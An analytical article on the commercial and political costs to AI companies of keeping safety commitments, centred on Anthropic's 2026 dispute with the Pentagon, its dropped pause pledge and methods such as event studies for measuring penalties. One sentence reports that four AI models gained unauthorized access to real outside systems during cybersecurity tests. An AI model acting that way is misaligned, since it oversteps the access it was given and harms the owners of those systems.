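# Market and political penalties for AI companies that keep safety commitments

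## Safety commitments, penalties and how a penalty is measured

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to limit how it builds, releases or uses its models, even to its own disadvantage. Companies make most of these promises voluntarily and can usually withdraw them. Whether a commitment lasts depends a good deal on what is lost by keeping it, who bears that loss, and who inside the company can decide to keep accepting it.

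In February 2026 one such promise led the US government to act against Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic and the Department of War (the Pentagon) had negotiated for months, without reaching agreement, over two exceptions to the military's lawful use of Claude: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then announced that he had ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), an article on the prospectus (form S-1) that Anthropic later filed to sell shares. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which bars it from certain government work. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War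 Pete Hegseth* that, to the best of its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

### What a commitment costs to keep

A use restriction is a contract term or policy that forbids certain uses of a model. It costs the company little until a customer wants a forbidden use. The company can then lose far more than the sales tied to that use, because the customer may refuse to buy anything on those terms. How long the company keeps losing sales depends partly on its reasons for the restriction. Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which better models might one day change. It also argued that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, an objection that better models would not remove.

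A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the model's dangers exceed the company's safeguards. The company gives up nothing until a model triggers the pause, but it can then lose its place at the front of the field because rivals carry on. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company was then worth around $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It removed the promise on February 24, 2026, the month investors valued it at $380 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on that decision, describes the replacement as a roadmap of nonbinding goals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in the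 same month that it kept its use restrictions despite government opposition.

Keeping a promise to test models and publish the results requires staff and computing time, causes some delay, and obliges a company to disclose its own faults. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). But these burdens are fairly predictable and leave the company free to go on building, which may be why Anthropic still accepts them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

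### How a penalty reaches the company

Lost public contracts are the most visible penalty, and often the easiest to count, because contracts usually state a sum. The law also limits this kind of loss. Anthropic argued that a designation under 10 USC 3252 can cover only the use of Claude on Department of War contracts, so a military contractor could keep using Claude for all its other customers.

Hegseth had implied something much broader, that anyone who does business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Such a threat can work without legal force, because cautious customers may leave anyway. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections, Nolan reported. This warning is weak evidence that customers have done so. The News International's *Anthropic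 warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that companies, and government contractors in particular, routinely caution investors about shifts in regulation. Anthropic's list of risks was also unusually long, at 69,800 words by Mills's published count, against 15,600 in Meta's filing.

Regulators can also penalise a company for its safety commitments. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic named "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" as possible results of its stance on AI safety. Regulatory action counts as a penalty for these commitments only if it is disproportionate, because a rule that falls equally on every developer of powerful models does not penalise any of them for their promises. In June 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the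 administration over a government order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention, because they were building something powerful enough to scare people. He thought OpenAI might hesitate over its own next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to the same kind of order. If OpenAI fully shares this risk, the risk is little evidence of a penalty for Anthropic's commitments.

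Consumers can punish a company through a boycott, though other consumers may offset it with a buycott, which is deliberate buying to support a company in a political dispute. Investors can punish a company by paying less for its shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A discount makes capital more expensive, because a company whose share price is 5% lower has to sell about 5% more shares to raise the same sum.

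A company can also lose sales without any hostile act. If it holds back a model and a less restrained rival does not, buyers go to whichever company has the better model. Mills reported that Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz found a stronger claim in the prospectus, that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models come to help build their own successors. The company would have to give up that work during a pause.

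### Which losses count as penalties

A loss is a penalty for keeping a commitment only if the company would have avoided it by giving the commitment up. Many of an AI company's setbacks have other causes. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which was slow growth for the company. Mowshowitz attributed this to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', customers' dislike of several releases, data-retention issues with the Fable model, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Someone who knew only about the Pentagon dispute might easily have attributed the slow growth to that dispute.

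Breaking a commitment can also cost a company money if customers, staff or investors valued the commitment. For Anthropic, that cost seems low so far. A published rating of its safety practices fell to 1.7 in October 2025, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, but its valuation kept rising by hundreds of billions of dollars, both before and after it dropped the pause commitment. This evidence is suggestive at best, because revenue was growing fast enough in those months that it could have hidden a moderate loss. A company deciding whether to keep a promise has to compare what it would lose by keeping it with what it would lose by breaking it, so the less it would lose by breaking the promise, the more any penalty for keeping it matters.

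### The event study

When a company's shares are traded, economists can estimate how a political attack affected its value with an event study, which measures how far the share price moved around the event beyond what the market's own movement predicts. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997), a standard survey of the method, describes an early study by James Dolley, who examined 95 stock splits from 1921 to 1931 and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. Dolley used raw price changes, but later researchers subtracted the general movement of the market, and by the late 1960s the method had essentially its present form.

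The researcher first picks an event window, often the day of the news and the day after, so as to catch announcements that come after trading closes. An earlier stretch of trading, the estimation window, shows how the share normally behaves. MacKinlay mentions 120 days as one choice and uses 250 in a study of company earnings. Over that stretch the researcher fits a straight line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The slope, beta, measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. The intercept, alpha, is the return it tends to earn on a day when the market stands still. Whatever part of the share's return the line does not explain is the abnormal return:

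abnormal return = actual return − alpha − (beta × market return)

Suppose the market rises 1% on the day a president attacks a company, and the company's share price, with a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero, falls 3%. The share price should have risen 1.2% based on the market's movement alone. The abnormal return is therefore −3% − 1.2% = −4.2%. If the company was worth $100 billion before the attack, its shareholders lost $4.2 billion to the attack, which is more than the $3 billion fall in the company's market value.

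Share prices also move for no visible reason, so the researcher has to check whether −4.2% is unusually large. Ge, Kurov and Wolfe (2018), in *Stock Market Reactions to Presidential Statements*, studied 19 companies that Donald Trump named on Twitter between November 2016 and July 2017. The daily abnormal returns of those companies had a standard deviation, a measure of their usual spread, of 1.24%. A return of −4.2% is more than three times that size, but a penalty of 0.5% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Longer windows make detection harder. If each day's variation is independent of the last, a daily standard deviation of 1.24% grows to about 8% (1.24 times the square root of 41) over the 41-day window in MacKinlay's earnings study. Event studies are therefore better suited to detecting sudden shocks than a gradual loss of customers to a rival, which they detect poorly.

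The results also depend on many small decisions. Ge and colleagues estimated normal behaviour on data from before the 2016 election, so that the tweets could not distort the baseline. They assigned tweets posted after the 4 p.m. close to the next trading day. They merged 45 tweets into 34 events, only eight of them negative, which gives little basis for conclusions about attacks. They also added two factors to the single-beta model of normal returns described above: the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the difference between shares with high and low book values relative to price.

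An event study assumes that investors react quickly and sensibly, and that the event is news to them. Before Anthropic had a share price, prediction markets on its value fell only about 4% after the disappointing third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz attributed the small drop to people already knowing about the rough patch. If investors expect an attack, the share price will likewise fall beforehand, and the event window will include only the rest of the drop. The abnormal return also excludes costs to others, such as those of a government office that has to replace a tool it relied on.

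### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Difference-in-differences is the usual alternative when the question concerns sales, say, or when no useful share price exists. The researcher takes a group that an event hit hard and a group that it hit less or not at all, measures both before and after, and subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (less exposed group after − less exposed group before)

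Suppose that after a designation, an AI supplier's sales to military contractors fall from $100 million to $90 million, while its sales to hospitals rise from $100 million to $120 million. Subtracting the hospital change (+$20 million) from the contractor change (−$10 million) gives an estimated effect of −$30 million, three times the visible fall in contractor sales.

That figure depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) describes as average outcomes in the two groups moving along parallel paths had the event not happened. Nobody can observe those outcomes, but a researcher can check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to common mistakes in such studies, points out that this check is impossible with only one measurement before the event and one after. Trends can also be parallel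 on one scale but not on another, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) stresses. If contractors bought $100 million and hospitals $10 million, and both amounts grew by 20% without any event, the trends would match in percentages but differ by $18 million in dollars.

In the Pentagon dispute, customers without military contract work could serve as a comparison group, because on Anthropic's reading the designation covers only that work. But the dispute may have alarmed them too. If the hospitals in the example had also cut their orders because of it, the drop in the comparison group would hide part of the damage, and the estimate would be too small.

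### Companies without a share price

Neither method works well for a private company. Outsiders learn its value only when it raises money, and it doesn't publish the sales figures by customer group that difference-in-differences requires. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026), at $965 billion in late May. The early months of the dispute fell between those two valuations, but so did much of the company's growth in revenue, from $10 billion in all of 2025 to an annual rate of $47 billion in May. Because the valuation rose 154%, we know the dispute did not ruin the company, but we can't tell what the company would have been worth without it.

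Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records no earlier public market for the Class A shares, so an event study of the share price cannot reach back to February. The first day of trading is not much help either. The shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They closed just above $97, up 17% from the offer price, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows, Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The gain is more striking because the market was falling, but a first-day jump mostly shows that the sellers set the offer price below what buyers would pay.

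By December 4 Anthropic's shares had traded on eleven days, and a 120-day estimation window will not be full until about May 2027. When there is too little data, MacKinlay describes setting alpha to zero and beta to one, so that the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. He recommends this only when no better method is possible, because it can bias the result. The bias could be large here. If Anthropic's true beta were 2, a 2% fall in the market would lower its share price by 4%, and a researcher using this method would attribute half of that fall to the day's news. At the market value of roughly $1.7 trillion implied by the first closing price, the error would be about $34 billion. Anthropic has asked a full federal appeals court to reconsider the designation, and the court could well decide before the estimation window is full.

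## Five views on whether safety commitments can survive pressure

Five views dominate the debate over whether an AI company can keep a safety commitment that brings market or political penalties. They overlap a good deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued both that caution can benefit a company and that no company can be cautious enough alone. Several of Anthropic's critics want binding rules as much as he does.

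### Companies drop commitments that become expensive

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its cautious image to attract money, staff and public goodwill while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

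Constantin (2026) pointed out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said they were united by alarm at a company that equates "its own dominance" with the greater good. The signatories can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its branding without agreeing on why the conduct changed or what the company should do instead.

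According to Constantin, CAIS charged in its announcement that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February "quietly" dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The third charge is the most relevant to whether safety commitments survive pressure. "Quietly" is debatable, since Anthropic's chief science officer explained the change to Time.

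Tech Trenches argued in the title of its essay that Anthropic kept every promise it could afford, which would explain why the company dropped its commitment to pause. The commitment was still in force in September 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, but the company removed it five months later at about twice that valuation. Although a richer company can afford more, a pause puts future growth at risk, and a high valuation consists mostly of expected growth. A pause could therefore have cost Anthropic's shareholders far more in February 2026 than in 2023. The dates don't prove that money was the reason, though. Anthropic's models grew more capable over the same period, which made an actual pause more likely and gave the company a reason to reconsider the commitment at any valuation.

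Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took a harsher view of the February change. In remarks published by the institute, Khlaaf said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer served the company's interest, and called the decision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

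Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). "Boy oh boy has that changed," Tegmark said of those bans in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On this account, the two exceptions that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon were what remained of a much wider ban, and Anthropic had given up the rest without any president attacking it.

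Some of the other evidence for this view is weaker. Before its share sale, Anthropic announced that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described the release as "commercially friendly". But that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through, and the models may have become better at recognising harmless ones.

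Anthropic had answered most of these charges before the November statement appeared. In September, responding to Coxon, a spokesperson told the London newspaper City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. A critic would reply that Anthropic had removed the pause commitment from that policy seven months earlier.

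Amodei gave a fuller answer in October to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine ways Anthropic had departed from its ideals. The list included deals for $500 billion in computing power, the weaker scaling policy, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business, said the policy changes gave the company necessary flexibility, and accepted that it could have handled the draft bill better. He countered with a list of safety measures that he called "very costly to us commercially". These included support for California's AI safety law, strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the Pentagon.

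Mowshowitz agreed that these measures had hurt Anthropic a lot, though he thought other legitimate considerations had forced it to act in several cases. The list is evidence against the view that companies drop every promise that hurts them badly. Defenders of that view can reply that the promises Anthropic kept didn't hurt it enough to drop, but they could say this whichever promises it kept. To test the view fairly, someone would have to estimate how much a promise would hurt a company before finding out whether the company kept it.

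### A reputation for caution wins customers and staff

Amodei has long argued that caution can be good business. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as showing "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", so that AI companies would compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". If customers prefer the more careful company, its rivals have to become more careful too, and a commitment that began as a sacrifice becomes standard practice.

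The best-known example came from the Pentagon dispute. In the days after President Trump's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT in US app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "applaudable" that a company had stood up to the government for its ethics and its business choices, but also described the government's response as potentially crippling. People can admire a company for keeping a promise and still expect it to suffer badly for it, so such praise supports only the claim that a reputation has value.

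Anthropic's opponents largely accept that claim. The signatories of the CAIS statement complained that safety branding attracts investors and employees. Minevich, in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (2026), rejected Anthropic's use restrictions but advised the company to build public goodwill and industry trust to strengthen its long-term position. The main disagreement is over whether a company has to keep its promises to keep its reputation.

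How well reputation protects a safety commitment depends on who can notice when it is broken. Millions of people heard about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and backing down would have been just as public. Far fewer people read scaling policies, and fewer still could judge whether a revised one is weaker. Reputation should therefore protect a simple use restriction better than a technical promise to pause. This is consistent with Anthropic's decisions in February 2026, when it kept its use restrictions but dropped its promise to pause.

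Employees are better placed than customers to notice whether a company keeps its safety commitments. They see unreleased models and internal arguments, and if they lose trust in the company, they may leave for a rival. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, relayed reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. A commitment that keeps such employees from leaving could be very valuable to a company that depends on a small number of researchers. But their threat to leave is much weaker if no other employer is more cautious.

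Investors are a third audience. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation for Anthropic would show that the market prefers safety to speed. The valuation would be a poor test of that preference, because the people who bought Anthropic's shares, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, were also paying for fast-growing revenue and powerful models.

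Amodei himself also pointed out a limit to the race to the top, telling Calvin that the strategy is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is right, a commitment that would make the company lose its lead also undermines the strategy the commitment was meant to serve. The belief that caution is rewarded therefore gives a company a reason to keep commitments that set it back moderately and to drop those that set it back most.

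### Control of the company decides the outcome

Supporters of protective ownership think the size of the penalty matters less than who decides whether to accept it. Ordinary shareholders lose money when a company turns down a profitable sale, and they can vote out directors who repeatedly make that choice. Supporters therefore want to give the deciding votes to people who will not gain from breaking a safety commitment.

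Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust follows this reasoning. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the board. Similarly, OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit in charge, and the OpenAI Foundation now controls the business that makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation serves a similar purpose, and Amodei has cited it to defend the company's political positions. According to MEXC, he wrote that Anthropic speaks up when it disagrees with the government because this status commits it to making AI benefit everyone.

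Public ownership adds to the pressure on safety commitments. SAN predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too safe, even if the company believed it had decided correctly, and that investors would say so on quarterly earnings calls. A board that shareholders can't replace could ignore that criticism.

Anthropic's second protection is its founder share, which gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely through that share, and that they and the employees together could overrule the trust. The trust would run the company only once enough founders had left. He also thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

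Founders with a majority can resist outside investors, but their majority doesn't stop them from changing their own minds. Trustees without a stake could in principle restrain the founders, but not if the founders and employees can outvote them. Someone who trusts Anthropic's commitments because of its ownership is therefore mostly trusting its seven founders. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, describes Anthropic's trust and board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It attributes the company's practical decisions more to fundraising and competition than to formal safeguards.

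Voting control also can't provide the money Anthropic needs. Mowshowitz put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Revenue will cover part of the difference, but he expected the company to need more computing power than it had ordered. Investors with no say over the board can still refuse to buy new shares or offer less for them, and the founders would have to take that into account.

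It is also unclear what it means for a commitment to survive. The trust already existed when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and when it dropped the pause commitment. A supporter can argue that the structure worked both times, because the company's leaders were free to decide on the merits and had concluded that pausing alone would achieve little. On that reading, the ownership structure protects the company's purpose, and its leaders may break a particular promise to serve that purpose. This offers little reassurance to outsiders who relied on the promise and can't easily tell whether the leaders changed their minds or gave in to investors.

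### Only rules that bind every company will work

According to this view, good leaders and loyal customers cannot save a commitment that rivals do not share. Amodei has moved towards this view. His September 2026 essay warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and called on the industry to slow down. By November he was asking Congress for legislation because, as VandeHei and Allen quoted him, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

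Suppose, using invented numbers, that two laboratories each earn $5 billion if both pause and $4 billion if neither does, because racing is expensive. If only one pauses, it earns $1 billion and its rival earns $9 billion. Each laboratory therefore earns more by racing, whether its rival pauses ($9 billion instead of $5 billion) or races ($4 billion instead of $1 billion). So both race and earn $4 billion each, although both would have preferred to pause together. Now suppose a law fines any laboratory $5 billion for racing. A laboratory that races then earns $4 billion if its rival pauses and loses $1 billion if its rival races, so pausing earns more in both cases.

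A voluntary agreement does not change the numbers in this way, because each laboratory still gains by breaking it. A law that covers only one of the two laboratories does not either. If the other is in a country that imposes no fine, it keeps racing and earns $9 billion, while the one that obeys the law earns $1 billion. Amodei has this problem in mind when he warns that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

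The leaders of the largest laboratories have endorsed much of this argument. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12, within nine hours of one another, the four biggest accepted slower development even if it reduced growth. OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation".

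None of them has to do anything until such rules exist, so endorsing the rules is easy. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". A company could honestly want rules, expect that none will come, and use their absence to excuse its own conduct. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the CAIS statement, addressed this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under the name So8res. He was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than others, but he was confident that anyone who takes on that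 task has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances".

Amodei's view allows for some action by a single company. He wrote in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. This suggests that a company can make short delays despite competition, and that common rules matter most for long ones.

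Some supporters of binding rules don't trust the companies to design them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom and argued that regulation can change what the market rewards. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that binds everyone could help whichever company is ahead when it starts. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

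### A government may choose suppliers that accept all lawful uses

The US government denies that it has penalised any company for being safe. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions as an attempt to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions, SAN reported. The argument is that in a democracy, the law and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and a contract that forbids some lawful uses gives part of that decision to unelected executives. The government may therefore buy from a supplier that accepts all lawful uses, and a company that refuses can still keep its principles and sell to someone else.

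Minevich made the case most bluntly: "No one elected Dario Amodei and we don't let Lockheed dictate targeting doctrine." He thought the central question was whether elected officials or technology executives should set the boundaries of national defence. He also said that Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI, admires Anthropic for having principles but disagrees with this one.

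Minevich also argued that federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of citizens and Pentagon policy already restricts autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was demanding a veto over things that were already illegal. This strengthens his complaint about authority but weakens any claim of practical harm, because if the military is already barred from doing these things, accepting the exceptions would barely restrict it further. The exceptions matter if the government changes its policy or reads the law more loosely than the company does, and then the dispute really would be over who decides.

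The comparison with Lockheed fits Anthropic's surveillance exception better than its autonomous weapons exception. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it considered current models unreliable. A manufacturer that won't supply its product for a use it considers unsafe is judging the product, and the people who built it may know more about its faults than military officers do. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agrees that such models make too many mistakes to control weapons, but she told the Associated Press that Amodei had "caused this mess" by exaggerating what the technology could do. The surveillance exception rests on a moral objection, so the charge of an unelected veto has more force there.

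Someone who accepts the argument against a veto may still doubt that the government's response was ordinary purchasing. The order to every federal agency and the supply-chain risk designation went well beyond declining a contract. Minevich, who objected to a veto, expected the courts to strike down the designation and feared its effect on Anthropic's commercial customers. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (Eastman, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court instead sided with the Pentagon in September 2026, accepting that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

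The government's motive does not change what the commitment cost Anthropic, because the company would have kept the work if it had dropped the restrictions. The motive does help predict what happens next. A buyer that only wants fewer restrictions has no further quarrel with the company once it finds another supplier, but an administration that wants to punish a company can look for other ways to do it, and other companies will take note.

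#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has attacked Anthropic's motives for seeking regulation. He called Amodei's November proposals an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often by burdening smaller competitors. Sacks wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million.

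Sacks had made similar charges in late 2025. He accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", 404 Media reported, and held the company mainly responsible for state rules that he said were hurting startups. Amodei replied that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing from damaging them. The California law at issue applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller companies don't bear the fixed costs of complying with it. But the exemption may also leave some dangerous models unregulated, since safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

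If Sacks is right, much of what looks like sacrifice is meant to gain an advantage over rivals. When a company promises to test its models and then persuades lawmakers to require the same tests of everyone, its rivals must bear the expense too. But this explains only some of Anthropic's commitments. Its refusal of two military uses did not raise any competitor's costs, and OpenAI promptly took over the classified work. Sacks's accusation also seems to conflict with CAIS's claim that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Both could be true if the company wants rules strict enough to burden startups and loose enough not to restrain itself, but establishing that would require comparing the bills clause by clause.

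Sacks also asks why the companies need rules at all. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports his challenge that they don't need Washington's permission to slow down. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", and the title of its report, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, gives his view of who is responsible. That view is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's. If developers must make sure that their technology is safe, they need some freedom to refuse uses for which they think it is unsafe, but the Pentagon wants suppliers to give up that freedom for every lawful use. The two views are compatible if developers are responsible for how a model behaves and the government alone is responsible for how it uses the model, but these responsibilities are nearly the same when a weapon is unreliable.

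### The facts that would settle the disagreement

Whether a supplier should be able to refuse a lawful military use is a question of values that no measurement can settle, but much of the rest of this dispute is about facts.

One question is how large political losses are and how long they last. In March 2026 Minevich thought losing the $200 million Pentagon contract threatened Anthropic far less than losing the cloud providers and defence contractors that might have to cut ties with it. If they did, he wrote, Anthropic "may not be viable in the United States for much longer". Those who expect a good reputation to carry a company through would predict a short shock. Duration may matter more than size, since a company with ample cash can survive one very bad quarter but will find it much harder to accept a modest loss every year. Other companies that presidents have attacked or consumers have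 boycotted offer a longer record than the few months since February.

It also matters whether the gains from keeping a commitment offset the losses. To do so, the gains would need to be financial, last about as long as the losses, and result from the commitment itself. A surge of downloads can overstate them, because many people who install an app never pay for it, those who do may leave when news coverage fades, and some might have chosen Claude anyway because they preferred the model.

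Whether competition does more damage than politics is harder to establish. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, citing its rivals, but kept its use restrictions in defiance of a president. This is only weak evidence that competition is the stronger force, because a long pause could have threatened the whole business, while the restrictions directly cost it one customer's work. A fair comparison would need cases in which political and competitive pressure threatened similar sums. If competition is the main danger, a friendlier administration would do little to preserve pause commitments unless it also imposed common rules.

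Finally, it is unclear whether protective ownership holds when tested. A trust or foundation that has never had to refuse anything profitable provides little evidence of how it would act under pressure. The best evidence comes from cases in which keeping to the mission would have cost a great deal and investors, staff or founders wanted to abandon it. Such cases are rare among AI companies, but foundations and trusts have controlled ordinary businesses for much longer. For Anthropic, the most revealing test would be a disagreement between the trustees and the founders.

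## What a company loses when a president attacks it

After the November 2016 election, Donald Trump named listed companies dozens of times on Twitter, sometimes to threaten them with a tax or a cancelled order. Barack Obama's accounts had almost never named one. Economists used Trump's posts to measure how much shareholders lose when a president attacks their company. Most of his complaints were about factories moving to Mexico or the price of military aircraft, and none were about safety commitments. But investors respond to a threat whatever the reason for it, so the posts give some idea of what an AI company risks by defying a president.

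### Posts about named companies

Ge and colleagues read each post and marked it as praise or criticism. On the day of a post, the share price moved an average of 0.64% in the direction of the post's tone, which is $640 million for a company worth $100 billion. The average was 1.14% between the election and the inauguration, but they could detect no effect after the inauguration. Over the five trading days after a post, they found that prices moved back enough to cancel the first move. That estimate is imprecise, but it makes a lasting effect of much more than 0.5% unlikely.

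*Under his thumb* (Brans and Scholtens, 2020) studied 100 posts from the two years after the election and measured abnormal returns on the day of each post and the day after. Across all the posts, share prices rose 0.10% on the first day and fell 0.07% on the second, neither distinguishable from chance. But after the 37 negative posts, they fell 0.37% on the first day and 0.71% on the second, about 1.1% in total. The reaction was clearest when the wording was strongly hostile. Praise had a smaller and less certain effect.

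These results conflict less than they appear to. Brans and Scholtens averaged gains after praise with losses after criticism, which largely cancel out. Ge and colleagues counted a rise after praise and a fall after criticism as the same kind of response, so both increase their average.

The two teams also judged tone differently. Ge and colleagues relied on context and checked their readings against Google's language software, which gave the same result 85% of the time. The software misclassified a post about the Japanese investor SoftBank as hostile because it contained the words "never" and "not", although Trump was boasting about the company's investment. Brans and Scholtens used SentiStrength, a program that scores emotional words and identifies negative emotion with about 73% accuracy, and then checked its results for errors. Any praise still misclassified as an attack would make the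 measured loss too small. Such a program also can't distinguish an empty insult from a serious threat, and may score a calmly worded plan to cancel a contract as neutral.

The apparent change at the inauguration is hard to interpret. Ge and colleagues thought the posts might have changed or investors might have grown used to them. But only three of their events after the inauguration were critical, one each about the retailer Nordstrom, the insurer Aetna and the manufacturer Rexnord. Three events are too few to show that attacks had stopped mattering, and Brans and Scholtens, whose sample runs about 15 months longer, did find losses.

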